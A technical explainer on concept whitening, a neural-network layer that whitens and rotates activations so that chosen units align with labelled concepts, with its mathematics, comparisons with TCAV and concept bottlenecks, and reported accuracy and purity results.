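# Concept whitening: tying each unit of a neural network to one labelled concept, and the limits of doing so

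## What it means to tie a unit to a concept

Concept whitening is a neural network layer that makes chosen units respond to concepts people have named. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) introduced it for image classifiers in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*. The user supplies example pictures of each concept, such as airplanes or beds, and training gives each concept its own unit. Anyone who then runs a new picture through the network can read off how strongly it activates the "airplane" unit. The method addresses an old problem in interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside trained networks. The units of an ordinary network come without labels, and the labels that researchers attach afterwards often fit badly.

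### Units and the latent space

An image classifier passes a picture through a stack of layers. In a convolutional network, each layer slides a set of small filters across the output of the layer before it. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers with one value for each region of the picture. A high value means the filter's pattern is strongly present in that region. A unit is one output channel, made up of a filter and its feature map. Units near the input tend to respond to edges and colours, while those near the end tend to respond to things like wheels, snow or faces. The final layers turn these responses into a score for each possible answer.

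A hidden layer is any layer between the picture and the answer. For one region, the values of all the layer's units form a list. If the layer has 512 units, the list is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. This space is the layer's latent space, and each unit is one of its axes.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, from ski resorts to airfields. It found that unit 150 of the 512 in the last convolutional layer had become an airplane detector, although the training labels did not include "airplane". They did include "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", scenes that do not always contain an airplane. On a different collection of pictures, guessing "airplane" whenever the unit's peak activation passed a fixed threshold gave 85.6% balanced accuracy, where chance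 is 50%.

Other units respond to more than one kind of thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They found no subtle look that these share, because images optimised to excite the unit contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

Ordinary training gives little reason to expect each unit to match one concept, because the training loss depends only on the network's final answer. If someone rotated a layer's latent space and had the next layer undo the rotation, every answer would stay the same, but each unit would respond to a mixture of what several units responded to before. *Network Dissection* (2017) points out that two representations can discriminate equally well but differ greatly in how interpretable they are. A unit can therefore respond to several things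 simply because the network's features lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the units' axes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this case from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Still, Zhou, Bau and colleagues found in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) that the units of trained networks were easier to interpret than the axes of a random, equally powerful basis.

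Researchers now disagree about how common the messy units are. Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its standard examples, and reports that 99–100% of the units in InceptionV1's last layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a unit in a language model contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But even if every unit is clean, training determines which concepts the units represent, so a network may have no unit for a concept someone wants, such as airplanes.

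### Three earlier ways to connect networks with concepts

The simplest approach is to leave the network unchanged and look for units that already match a concept. Bau and colleagues count a unit as active wherever its map is in the top 1% of its values over all pictures, and use a separate segmentation model to mark where each concept appears. The score is intersection over union (IoU): the area where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of the two holds. They name each unit after the highest-scoring of 1,825 concepts. Unit 150 classifies airplanes well but scores only 9.0% for "airplane". IoU limits how high a rare concept can score. Every unit is active on 1% of all positions, so a concept that covers only 0.1% of them cannot score above 10%.

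Whether a concept matches any unit depends on luck. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in ResNet, the best network in the original comparison, only a small fraction of units score above 4% for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. A unit's label also gives no information about the rest of the layer. In the scene classifier, unit 150 is one of several that match "airplane", but its label doesn't reveal the others.

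A layer can represent a concept without any single unit representing it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) therefore look for a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units. To find the direction for "airplane", an analyst would collect airplane photographs (30 were enough in some of their experiments) and random ones, feed both sets through the trained network, and fit a linear classifier that separates them in one layer's latent space. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the airplane side.

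Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), then measures how a class score changes when the activations move slightly along v. For a picture with activations z and class score h, this sensitivity is the directional derivative ∇h(z) · v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which the sensitivity is positive. A score of 0.9 for the concept "airplane" and the class "airfield" would mean that in nine out of ten airfield pictures, a small push towards "airplane" raises the airfield score. Any set of pictures yields a vector, even a random set, so Kim and colleagues refit the vector, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

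A concept bottleneck model has labelled concepts built in from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a network of the form f(g(x)). The first part, g, predicts k concepts from the picture x, with one unit for each concept. The second part, f, computes the answer from those k predictions alone. The paper's bird classifier predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and uses them to pick one of 200 species. A person can therefore correct a predicted attribute and see how the answer changes.

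Bottleneck models need each training picture to be labelled with its concepts as well as its answer, and the list of concepts has to be rich enough for the task. On bird pictures, the best bottleneck model named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. On knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts that radiologists use for grading, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard one.

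### The case against an unconstrained latent space

Chen and colleagues wanted some units to stand for named concepts, without making the prediction depend on those units alone. TCAV can analyse a network without changing it, but they argue for changing the network, mostly on geometric grounds.

Suppose a layer has two units, and its outputs for a set of pictures cluster around the point (10, 10). Airplane pictures average (11, 10) and bed pictures (10, 11). Measured from the centre of the cluster, the two concepts are perpendicular, but measured from the origin they point almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of about 0.995 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). Subtracting the mean fixes this, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't fix elongation. If the two units rise and fall together, the cluster stretches along a diagonal, and two unrelated concepts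 at the same end still point nearly the same way. In a standard scene classifier, Chen and colleagues measured an average similarity of about 0.74 between pictures of different concepts. It stayed at about 0.74 when they added a training loss for classifying the concepts, so a layer can distinguish concepts and still represent them in similar directions.

They also object that information about a concept may be scattered over many units, so that even a well-matched unit holds only part of it. A concept vector can combine the parts, but only if a linear classifier can pick the concept out, and ordinary training does not guarantee that. In support of this concern, Koh and colleagues found that linear classifiers fitted to a standard bird network got 9.3% of the concept labels wrong, compared with 3.4% or less for the bottleneck models.

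I think the geometric part is weaker against TCAV than against its relatives.

A linear classifier with an intercept finds the same boundary direction wherever the cloud sits, and it can also allow for the cloud's shape. The objection applies fully to methods that take the average direction of a concept's examples. Kim and colleagues also expect the vectors of related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, to overlap. They use this overlap for fine comparisons, which a method can't make if it forces every pair of axes apart.

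Concept whitening centres and decorrelates a layer's activations, then rotates them so that each concept's examples score high on an assigned axis. The examples can come from a separate collection, so nobody has to label the airplanes in the scene photographs. The layer keeps all its units. If three axes in a layer of 512 are assigned to concepts, the other 509 have no assigned concept, and later layers use them all.

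Concept whitening differs from a bottleneck mainly in that it "does not force the concepts to be learned as an intermediate step", as Chen and colleagues write. This freedom helps accuracy, but there is no guarantee that the network uses the airplane unit at all when it classifies a picture as "airfield". Koh and colleagues call a path that bypasses the concepts a side channel, and note that it rules out intervening on one concept in isolation. Chen and colleagues write that their method "only enlightens what the network is doing", and that fully explaining each computation would require more constraints and reduce flexibility.

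### Four questions about a named unit

Whether a unit deserves the name "airplane" depends on four properties, and a unit could have any three of them and lack the other.

Purity is how well a unit's activation ranks examples of its concept above everything else. Chen and colleagues measure it by the AUC, which for an airplane unit is the probability that a random airplane picture activates the unit more than a random picture of something else (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). Purity is the easiest of the four properties to measure, and most of the published evidence on concept whitening is about it. A unit that fires on airplanes against any background and also on whales lacks purity. It could still be the only unit in the layer that carries information about airplanes, and later layers could still use it to recognise airfields, discounting its activation whenever other units respond to water.

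A unit has grounding if it responds to the concept itself and not to the things that usually accompany it. If every airplane in the test pictures were in the sky and everything else were indoors, a sky detector would get a perfect AUC. It might also be the layer's only signal about airplanes, and later layers might raise the score for "airfield" when it fires. But it would not respond to an airplane parked in a hangar. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they put concept whitening in the second layer of a scene classifier. The pictures that most activated the "airplane" axis generally showed a white or grey object on a blue background.

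Containment means that information about the concept is in its own unit and nowhere else. A layer with two equally good airplane detectors lacks containment, even if both are pure and grounded and later layers use both. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, show how easy it is to miss a failure of containment. They used a linear classifier to find the directions that carry a person's gender in the language model BERT's representations of short biographies. Those directions predicted gender as well as the full latent space did, but substantial information about gender remained outside them.

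The last question is whether later layers use the unit in the way its name suggests. Even a unit that detects airplanes perfectly goes unused if the next layer gives it no weight and the network recognises airfields by their runways. Researchers usually test use by removing units. Bau and colleagues set to zero the four units that mattered most for "ski resort", which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 units lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed. Earlier removal experiments had suggested that highly selective units may harm a network. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) disputes this and finds such units crucial for recognising specific classes.

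A label is faithful, meaning it matches what the network computes, only if all four properties hold. Work on bottleneck models gives practical reasons to test each property separately. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurate concept predictions can carry extra information about the answer that has nothing to do with the concept, a problem called leakage. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds that concept predictions can misrepresent their concepts without leakage, and that the classifier that takes them as input can use leaked information even when the predictions are sound.

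## How concept whitening gives each concept its own axis

A concept whitening layer replaces one normalization layer in an ordinary network. It centres, rescales and decorrelates the activations, a step called whitening, and then rotates them by multiplying them by an orthogonal matrix Q. Chen and colleagues took the whitening step from earlier work on faster training, but their use of the rotation to assign a concept to each axis is new.

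### From batch normalization to whitening

Networks train on small groups of pictures called mini-batches. Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015 to speed up training. For each unit, such a layer subtracts the mean over the current mini-batch and divides by the standard deviation. Full whitening would also remove the correlations between units. This was part of the original motivation for batch normalization, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023), but decorrelating the units for every mini-batch took too much computation.

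A layer with two units is enough to see the difference. Suppose that its centred activations have the covariance matrix

Σ = [[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]].

Each unit has a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5, so the two tend to rise and fall together. Pictures of concept A average (2, 1) and pictures of concept B average (1, 2), both measured from the centre of the data. The cosine similarity of these means is 0.8, so the angle between them is about 37°. Batch normalization divides both coordinates by the same number, √2.5, so the angle doesn't change.

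Whitening stretches or squeezes the data along the directions in which the data themselves vary. Here the cloud is longest along the diagonal (1, 1), where its variance is 4, and shortest along (1, −1), where its variance is 1. Halving the long direction and leaving the short one alone gives a variance of 1 in every direction. To find these directions in general, one decomposes the covariance matrix as Σ = DΛDᵀ, where the columns of D are the directions (the eigenvectors) and the diagonal matrix Λ holds their variances (the eigenvalues). The whitening matrix is then

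W = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ = [[0.75, −0.25], [−0.25, 0.75]].

Multiplying by W moves A's mean to (1.25, 0.25) and B's to (0.25, 1.25). The cosine of the angle between them falls from 0.8 to about 0.38, so the angle grows to 67°. It stays below 90° because whitening makes the units uncorrelated over all the data, which doesn't require the means of two chosen subsets to be orthogonal.

Chen and colleagues measured a similar change in a real network. They put concept whitening in the 16th layer of a ResNet18 scene classifier, with seven named concepts. The average similarity between pictures of different concepts fell from 0.74 to 0.05. The second number is low partly because individual pictures differ in many ways unrelated to the concepts. Relative to the similarity between pictures of the same concept, the similarity between pictures of different concepts fell from 0.94 to 0.35, which is close to the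 change in the example.

The matrix W above is the ZCA (zero-phase component analysis) whitening matrix. A simpler choice, PCA whitening, omits the first D in the formula, so the data stays in the coordinates of the eigenvectors. *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (2018), which built whitening into a network layer, found that PCA whitening trained poorly because of "stochastic axis swapping", in which the eigenvectors can come out in a different order for each mini-batch, so a unit's meaning keeps changing. ZCA whitening rotates the data back to the original axes and, of all whitening transforms, changes the data least in squared distance. Stability matters even more in concept whitening because the layer recomputes W for every mini-batch but keeps Q fixed for many mini-batches. If W swapped two axes between updates of Q, Q would match them to the wrong concepts.

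### Approximating the whitening matrix

Eigenvectors are slow to compute on graphics processors, and the computation sometimes fails to converge. Chen and colleagues therefore borrow a method from Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, which approximates W by repeated matrix multiplication. It first divides Σ by its trace, the sum of the units' variances. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix Σ_N lie between 0 and 1, which guarantees that the next part converges. Starting from P₀ = I, the identity matrix, Newton's iteration computes

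P_k = ½(3P_{k−1} − P_{k−1}³Σ_N)

for a fixed number of steps T, and the approximation to W is P_T divided by the square root of the trace.

In the example the trace is 5, so the eigenvalues 4 and 1 become 0.8 and 0.2. After two steps the variance is within 0.1% of 1 along the long direction, but only 0.67 along the short one. After five steps both variances equal 1 to three decimal places.

Directions that hold a small share of the variance converge slowly, and a large layer has many of them. In a layer with 512 units, the average direction holds 1/512 of the total variance. By the same formula, a direction with that share has a variance of only about 0.11 after five steps and needs about ten to reach 1. Huang and colleagues consider incomplete whitening an advantage because the small directions may be mostly noise, which full whitening would amplify. When they varied the number of steps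 in a network that classifies small pictures, seven gave clearly worse test accuracy, and they settled on five. The concept whitening layer in the PyTorch Concepts library, *torch_concepts.nn.ConceptWhitening*, also uses five by default.

Stopping early suits a method meant to speed up training, but in concept whitening it can leave part of the latent space elongated, which is the fault whitening was supposed to remove. The correlations seem to be small in practice, though: on test images, Chen and colleagues found almost none between the axes in any of the layers they plotted.

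The iteration is also fast. For a layer with 128 units, Huang and colleagues measured 13.9 milliseconds for the forward and backward passes with five steps, compared with 35.0 for whitening by eigenvectors and 13.6 for an ordinary convolution.

At test time the layer has to process single pictures, from which it can't estimate a covariance, so it uses running averages of the means and whitening matrices from training. Since these no longer change, the layer becomes one fixed linear map. Huang and colleagues point out that such a map can be merged into a neighbouring convolution, where it adds no computation. This is also true of the map that includes Q. If the layer directly follows a convolution, as batch normalization often does, the "airplane" unit in the finished network is one filter of that convolution.

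### The freedom to rotate

Whitened data have the same variance in every direction, so they stay white under any rotation. If W is a whitening matrix and Q is orthogonal (QᵀQ = I), then QᵀW is also a whitening matrix, because the rotated data have covariance QᵀIQ = I. *Stochastic Whitening Batch Normalization* (2021) also notes this freedom to choose Q, and adds that the ZCA matrix is the only symmetric whitening matrix. A method that whitens only to speed up training does not need this freedom. In a layer of 512 units, a rotation has 130,816 independent angles, and concept whitening uses some of them to align axes with concepts.

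Call the columns of Q q₁, q₂ and so on. Column q_j is the direction of axis j in the whitened space. A picture with activations z has the whitened activations W(z − μ), where μ is the mean, and its score on axis j is q_jᵀW(z − μ). The user supplies a concept dataset for each of k concepts. Let m_j be the average of the whitened activations over the examples of concept j. The alignment objective is then to maximise

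q₁ᵀm₁ + q₂ᵀm₂ + … + q_kᵀm_k, subject to QᵀQ = I.

The formula maximizes the average score of each concept's examples on that concept's axis. Every concept counts equally, however many examples it has. The formula has no penalty for other pictures that score high on the axis, but two constraints limit this indirectly. Whitening fixes the score's mean at 0 and its variance at 1 over the main data, so the pictures can't all score high on an axis, and orthogonality prevents two concepts from sharing a direction.

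Suppose the user of the two-unit layer names only concept A. The best axis then points exactly at A's whitened mean, in the direction (0.98, 0.20). A's pictures average 1.27 on this axis, and B's average 0.49.

If the user names B as well, the best pair of axes is (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. A's pictures now average 1.25 on A's axis and 0.25 on B's, and B's pictures average 1.25 on B's axis and 0.25 on A's. Naming B has roughly halved the average score of B's pictures on A's axis, and has lowered that of A's pictures by about 0.02.

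No rotation can remove both remaining 0.25s. The axes are 90° apart and the means only 67° apart, so each mean lies 11° inside its axis. Turning both axes by 11° towards B's side would bring A's average score on B's axis to zero but raise B's score on A's axis back to 0.49. The means of closely related concepts are separated by a smaller angle, so the remaining scores are larger, which becomes a serious problem for concepts that overlap.

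### An exact solution for the simplest case

If the network weights are fixed and each picture has one activation vector, a short calculation gives the best Q. The concept means m₁ to m_k form the first k columns of a square matrix M. The other columns, for the free axes (those with no assigned concept), are zeros. The alignment objective is then tr(QᵀM), the sum of the diagonal entries of QᵀM. Finding the best Q is a form of the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which is to find the rotation that best fits one set of points onto another.

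Any square matrix has a singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with entries s₁, s₂, … that are never negative. Because the trace doesn't change when one moves the last factor of a product to the front,

tr(QᵀM) = tr(QᵀUSVᵀ) = tr(VᵀQᵀUS).

The matrix Z = VᵀQᵀU is a product of orthogonal matrices and is therefore orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The objective equals s₁z₁₁ + s₂z₂₂ + …, which is at most s₁ + s₂ + …. It reaches this maximum when Z = I, which means Q = UVᵀ. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) gives the same solution and credits it to Schönemann.

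The matrix Q = UVᵀ is the polar factor of M. This means M = QP, where Q is a rotation and P = VSVᵀ is a symmetric stretch. Since QᵀM = P, the matrix P lists the average score of each concept on each named axis. Because P is symmetric, at the optimum airplane pictures score exactly as high on the "bed" axis, on average, as bed pictures do on the "airplane" axis. In the two-unit example, M is [[1.25, 0.25], [0.25, 1.25]], which is already symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so Q is the identity and P = M.

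If no concept's mean is a weighted sum of the others, M fixes the named axes. The free axes can be any set of perpendicular directions in the remaining dimensions, because the objective has the same value for every such set.

UVᵀ may include a reflection as well as a rotation. *Heterogeneous Sheaf Neural Networks* (2024) gives the standard correction for cases that require a pure rotation. When a layer has free axes, the correction doesn't worsen the objective, since reversing a free axis leaves it unchanged.

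### From a feature map to one score

In a convolutional layer, a picture has one activation vector for each region. The concept whitening layer treats each of these vectors as a separate example when it computes the mean and covariance. If the feature maps measure 7 by 7, a mini-batch of 64 pictures supplies 3,136 vectors. The layer then applies the same whitening and rotation to every vector, so the output has one feature map for each axis.

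A concept dataset labels whole pictures, however, so the alignment objective needs a single score for each picture on each axis. Chen and colleagues tried four ways to reduce a feature map to one number: the mean of all values, the maximum, the mean of the positive values, and the mean after max-pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each small window of the map.

A 4 by 4 map might have the value 8 in one region, containing a small airplane, and 0 everywhere else. Its mean is 0.5 and its maximum is 8. With 2 by 2 windows, the four window maxima are 8, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 2. A second picture, with a faint texture that gives 1 in every region, scores 1 by all these rules. Only the plain mean therefore ranks the texture above the airplane.

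Chen and colleagues chose the mean after max-pooling because it worked for both objects, which usually occupy one place, and textures, which spread over the image. It behaves much like a maximum in deep layers, where the maps are small and have few pooling windows, and more like a mean in early layers, where the maps are large.

The choice of rule affects what an axis comes to represent. In the second layer of ResNet18, the pictures that most activated the "bed" axis had warm colours under the chosen rule, but seemed to share boundaries between colours under the maximum. The pictures that most activated the "person" axis had dark backgrounds with vertical lights under the chosen rule, and dense textures under the plain mean.

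The pooled score is used only to align the axis and to help people read it. In *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, Barton, Le and colleagues report that the classification loss in their variant of the layer operates on the full feature maps. As a result, the guarantees of whitening apply to the scores of individual regions, not to the pooled scores of whole pictures. A maximum tends to pick out positive values, so pooled scores don't average zero. Two axes can also be uncorrelated across regions but have correlated picture scores. For instance, an airplane and a runway occupy different regions but often appear in the same photograph.

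### Why training turns Q in small steps

Chen and colleagues don't use the exact solution. They classify the alignment problem as a linear programme with quadratic constraints, "which is generally NP-hard", and conclude that they can't solve it directly. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This is true of the class as a whole, because quadratic constraints can encode very hard problems. But a linear objective with the single constraint QᵀQ = I is easy to solve, because the polar factor gives the exact answer. So the remark doesn't apply to their objective as written, with one vector for each picture.

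With max-pooling, the region with the highest value in a window depends on the direction of the axis, so the score is no longer linear in Q, and the objective can have several local maxima. One could still fix the regions that currently have the highest values, use the polar factor to solve the resulting linear problem exactly, and then choose the regions again. No round of this procedure can lower the objective, because the newly chosen regions score at least as high as the old ones. It might still stop at a local maximum, as gradient methods can.

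Training on mini-batches is a practical reason to take small steps. The earlier layers change throughout training, so the concept means drift, and each mini-batch gives only a noisy estimate of them. A running average would deal with the noise, but recomputing the exact solution every few batches could still rearrange hundreds of axes that the later layers already rely on, because that solution leaves the free axes undetermined.

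The actual update comes from Wen and Yin's *A feasible method for optimization with orthogonality constraints* (2013). An ordinary gradient step would add a multiple of m_j to each q_j, after which the axes would no longer have length 1 or be perpendicular. The Cayley transform avoids this. Let G be the matrix whose column j is −m_j for each named axis and zero for each free axis, and let K = GQᵀ − QGᵀ. The new matrix is

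Q_new = (I + (η/2)K)⁻¹(I − (η/2)K)Q,

where η is the step size. Since Kᵀ = −K, the factor in front of Q is always a rotation, and Q stays orthogonal.

In the two-unit layer, suppose only A has a named axis and Q starts as the identity. The axis then has to turn 11.3°, and a step with η = 0.4 turns it 5.7°, about halfway. In a larger layer, a single step rotates the space only within the span of the named axes and the columns of G. With three concepts, that span has at most six of the 512 dimensions, so most of the free axes barely move.

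K is also zero when an axis points directly away from its concept, which is the worst possible direction. The update could in principle get stuck there. Chen and colleagues argue that such points are very likely saddle points, and that mini-batch noise moves training off them.

### Two alternating steps

For each mini-batch of scene photographs, the network takes an ordinary training step. The photographs pass through the earlier layers, the whitening, the current Q and the later layers. The gradient of the classification loss then passes back through the network, including the whitening calculation, and updates the weights before and after the concept whitening layer, while Q stays fixed.

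Training includes an alignment step after every 20 mini-batches. The network processes a mini-batch of examples for each concept, and the training procedure computes G from their scores and blends it with earlier gradients to reduce noise. It then searches along the curve of possible rotations for a good step size and updates Q with the Cayley transform, keeping all other weights fixed. Each alignment step usually takes fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 matrix inversions, and Chen and colleagues saw no significant slowdown in training. In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) instead aligned Q once every five passes through their data, in a network that predicts where people in a simulated rescue mission intend to go.

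The alignment step therefore gives the earlier layers no gradient. If those layers respond to airplanes and whales in the same way, the alignment objective can't make them learn the difference, because it can only rotate the space they produce. The PyTorch Concepts library stores the whitening matrix and the rotation as values "invisible to the optimizer", the part of the software that changes weights. Barton and colleagues, who include Rudin, one of the inventors of concept whitening, call the frozen earlier layers a limitation and suggest training them on the alignment objective too, to separate the concepts better.

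Chen and colleagues write that concept whitening "shapes the latent space through training", and it does so indirectly. The classification gradient reaches the earlier layers through Q and the whitening, so their weights adapt to a latent space with these axes. But that gradient trains those layers to separate airplanes from other things only if the separation helps classify scenes. In a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, errors in the concept predictions can directly change the layers that produce them.

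### One concept gives a linear probe

With a single concept, alignment amounts to a much older calculation, using least squares to fit a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on the activations of a trained network. Suppose that the concept's examples are a random sample of the pictures showing it in the main data, which also supply μ and Σ, and that a share p of all pictures in those data show the concept. Each picture is labelled y = 1 if it shows the concept and y = 0 if it doesn't, and the probe is fitted by least squares to predict y from the activations z.

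The probe's best weights are Σ⁻¹Cov(z, y), where Cov(z, y) is the vector of each unit's covariance with the label. If δ is the concept's mean activation minus the mean activation over all the data, then Cov(z, y) = pδ, so the best weights are pΣ⁻¹δ.

In concept whitening, the concept's whitened mean is Wδ, and its axis is q = Wδ/|Wδ|. The score of a picture is

qᵀW(z − μ) = δᵀWᵀW(z − μ)/|Wδ| = δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)/|Wδ|,

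because WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The units again get weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. For concept A in the example, both methods weight the two units in the ratio 0.875 to −0.125. They differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so they rank all pictures in the same order.

The link extends to several concepts. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) shows that the rotation Q of whitened data that best predicts a set of targets by least squares is the one that maximises a trace of the form tr(QᵀM), where M is built from the covariance between data and targets. This is the alignment objective if the targets are concept labels, each divided by its concept's frequency. With more than one concept, the axes must be perpendicular to each other, so each axis generally points in a different direction from its own best probe.

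Purity depends only on how an axis ranks pictures. In a frozen network with exact whitening and one vector for each picture, the axis for a single concept therefore has the same purity as a least-squares probe on the original activations. If a network with concept whitening has higher purity than a concept vector from an unmodified network, there must be another cause, which could be the further training with the layer in place, the pooling, the other named concepts, or a difference in how the researchers fitted the concept vector.

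The equivalence also depends on where the examples come from. Chen and colleagues took their concept examples from MS COCO, a collection of photographs with boxes drawn around objects. They cropped each object out along its box, but computed the mean and the covariance from the scene photographs. The average for "airplane" therefore differs from the average scene both because the pictures show airplanes and because they are close crops of single objects. An axis fitted to that average points partly towards whatever close crops have in common. A probe that compared cropped airplanes with other cropped objects would not have this problem.

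### What the layer costs in accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested whether concept whitening reduces accuracy on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They took four trained networks, replaced one batch normalization layer in each with concept whitening, and trained them for one more epoch (one pass through the photographs). Each of five runs used three concepts chosen at random from 80 kinds of object in MS COCO. The table shows the percentage of test photographs for which the network's first answer was correct (top-1) or the correct answer was among its first five (top-5), averaged over runs and over different positions of the concept whitening layer.

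| Network | Top-1, original | Top-1, with concept whitening | Top-1, change | Top-5, original | Top-5, with concept whitening | Top-5, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 | −0.3 | 84.2 | 83.8 | −0.4 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 | −0.6 | 84.6 | 84.2 | −0.4 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 | +0.2 | 85.1 | 85.2 | +0.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 | +0.2 | 85.2 | 85.6 | +0.4 |

The differences are small and go both ways. The position of the concept whitening layer matters a little in the two ResNets. ResNet18's accuracy was 54.0% with concept whitening in each layer tested from the 4th to the 10th, and 53.5% with it in the 16th. ResNet50's accuracy fell from about 55.3% when the layer was near the input to about 54.6% when it was near the output. VGG16 and DenseNet161 showed no clear trend. Going from three concepts to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage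 point.

Concept whitening can be expected to reduce accuracy only slightly, because rotation destroys no information and the later layers can adapt to it or even partly undo it. Whitening can also raise accuracy by itself. When Huang and colleagues replaced only the first batch normalization layer of a ResNet50 with their whitening, without aligning any axis with a concept, its error on ImageNet fell from 23.95% to 23.28%. The Places365 figures therefore combine any benefit from whitening, any harm from alignment, and the effect of an extra epoch of training. The small gains for ResNet50 and DenseNet161 don't show that aligning axes with concepts improves a classifier, and a benefit from whitening could hide some of the harm from alignment.

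Accuracy can fall further when the layer has to do more. Barton and colleagues trained their variant with up to 38 detailed concepts, sorted into broader groups, on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and on a collection of bird photographs. Most losses in accuracy were below 2%, and all were below 5%. Accuracy fell most when the layer was in the 8th position they tried on the scenes and the 5th on the birds, so they recommend choosing its position separately for each task.

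## Whether the unit responds to its concept and to little else

Training with concept whitening raises the average score of airplane pictures on the "airplane" axis, but a high average doesn't show that the axis responds only to airplanes. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) makes the same point about labels for ordinary units, which may fire strongly on many things besides the labelled concept. Testing purity therefore requires pictures both with and without the concept.

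Chen and colleagues compute the AUC (area under the curve) from the axis's pooled scores. The AUC is the share of pairs of one airplane picture and one other picture in which the airplane picture scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three airplane pictures score 5, 4 and 2, and four other pictures score 3, 1, 1 and 0. The airplane picture scores higher in every one of the 12 pairs except (2, 3), so the AUC is 11/12, or 0.92.

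The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so nobody has to choose a threshold above which the unit counts as active. Adding more pictures without airplanes also leaves the AUC about the same, as long as they are of the same kinds as before. These properties make layers and methods easy to compare, but they also mean that a unit with a high AUC can be a poor detector of a rare concept.

### The 2020 purity experiment

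Like the concept examples, the test pictures were crops of the 80 kinds of object in MS COCO. Chen and colleagues picked 14 of these concepts at random, in two groups of seven. The first group was airplane, bed, bench, boat, book, horse and person, and the second was bus, car, dining table, potted plant, sink, umbrella and wine glass. For each group they trained eight networks, each with concept whitening in a different even-numbered layer, from the 2nd to the 16th. They tested whether each axis ranked crops of its own concept above crops of the other 79, of which 73 had no axis in that network.

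"Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition" compared these axes with three ways of finding the same concepts in an unmodified scene classifier. Two of them, TCAV and interpretable basis decomposition, fit a vector to each concept, and a picture's score was the projection of its activations onto that vector. Interpretable basis decomposition explains a class score as a sum of contributions from concept directions. The third method used the best filter, the single unit with the highest AUC for the concept.

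The concept whitening axes were usually the purest across the 14 concepts and eight layers. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on pictures of skin lesions, with two concepts taken from the patients' records. Concept whitening gave a purer axis for "age under 20", but all the methods were about equal for "size at least 10 mm".

For three of the object concepts, they also report how the AUC depends on the rule that turns a feature map into one score.

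| Pooling rule | Airplane, layer 2 | Airplane, layer 16 | Bed, layer 2 | Bed, layer 16 | Person, layer 2 | Person, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.820 | 0.981 | 0.687 | 0.853 | 0.714 | 0.918 |
| Maximum | 0.716 | 0.992 | 0.589 | 0.904 | 0.759 | 0.969 |
| Mean of positive values | 0.798 | 0.992 | 0.614 | 0.924 | 0.757 | 0.968 |
| Mean after max-pooling (the rule they chose) | 0.818 | 0.993 | 0.692 | 0.906 | 0.757 | 0.966 |

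Depth makes the largest difference. Under the chosen rule, the "airplane" axis puts 18% of pairs in the wrong order at layer 2, where axes respond mostly to colour and texture, and 0.7% at layer 16. For the "bed" axis, the share falls from 31% to 9%.

The results also depend on the pooling rule. At layer 2, replacing the chosen rule with the maximum lowers the results for "airplane" and "bed" by about 0.10 each, but not for "person". At layer 16, the plain mean is the worst rule for all three concepts. The chosen rule is always close to the best, although the mean of positive values does better for "bed" at layer 16. The same rule supplies the scores for both alignment and testing, so the table doesn't show how much of each difference comes from a better axis rather than a better way of reading it.

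### Why the comparison with concept vectors is uneven

The best filter is a demanding baseline because it is chosen from all the filters in a layer, separately for each concept. Beating it is good evidence that concept whitening produces purer units than ordinary training does.

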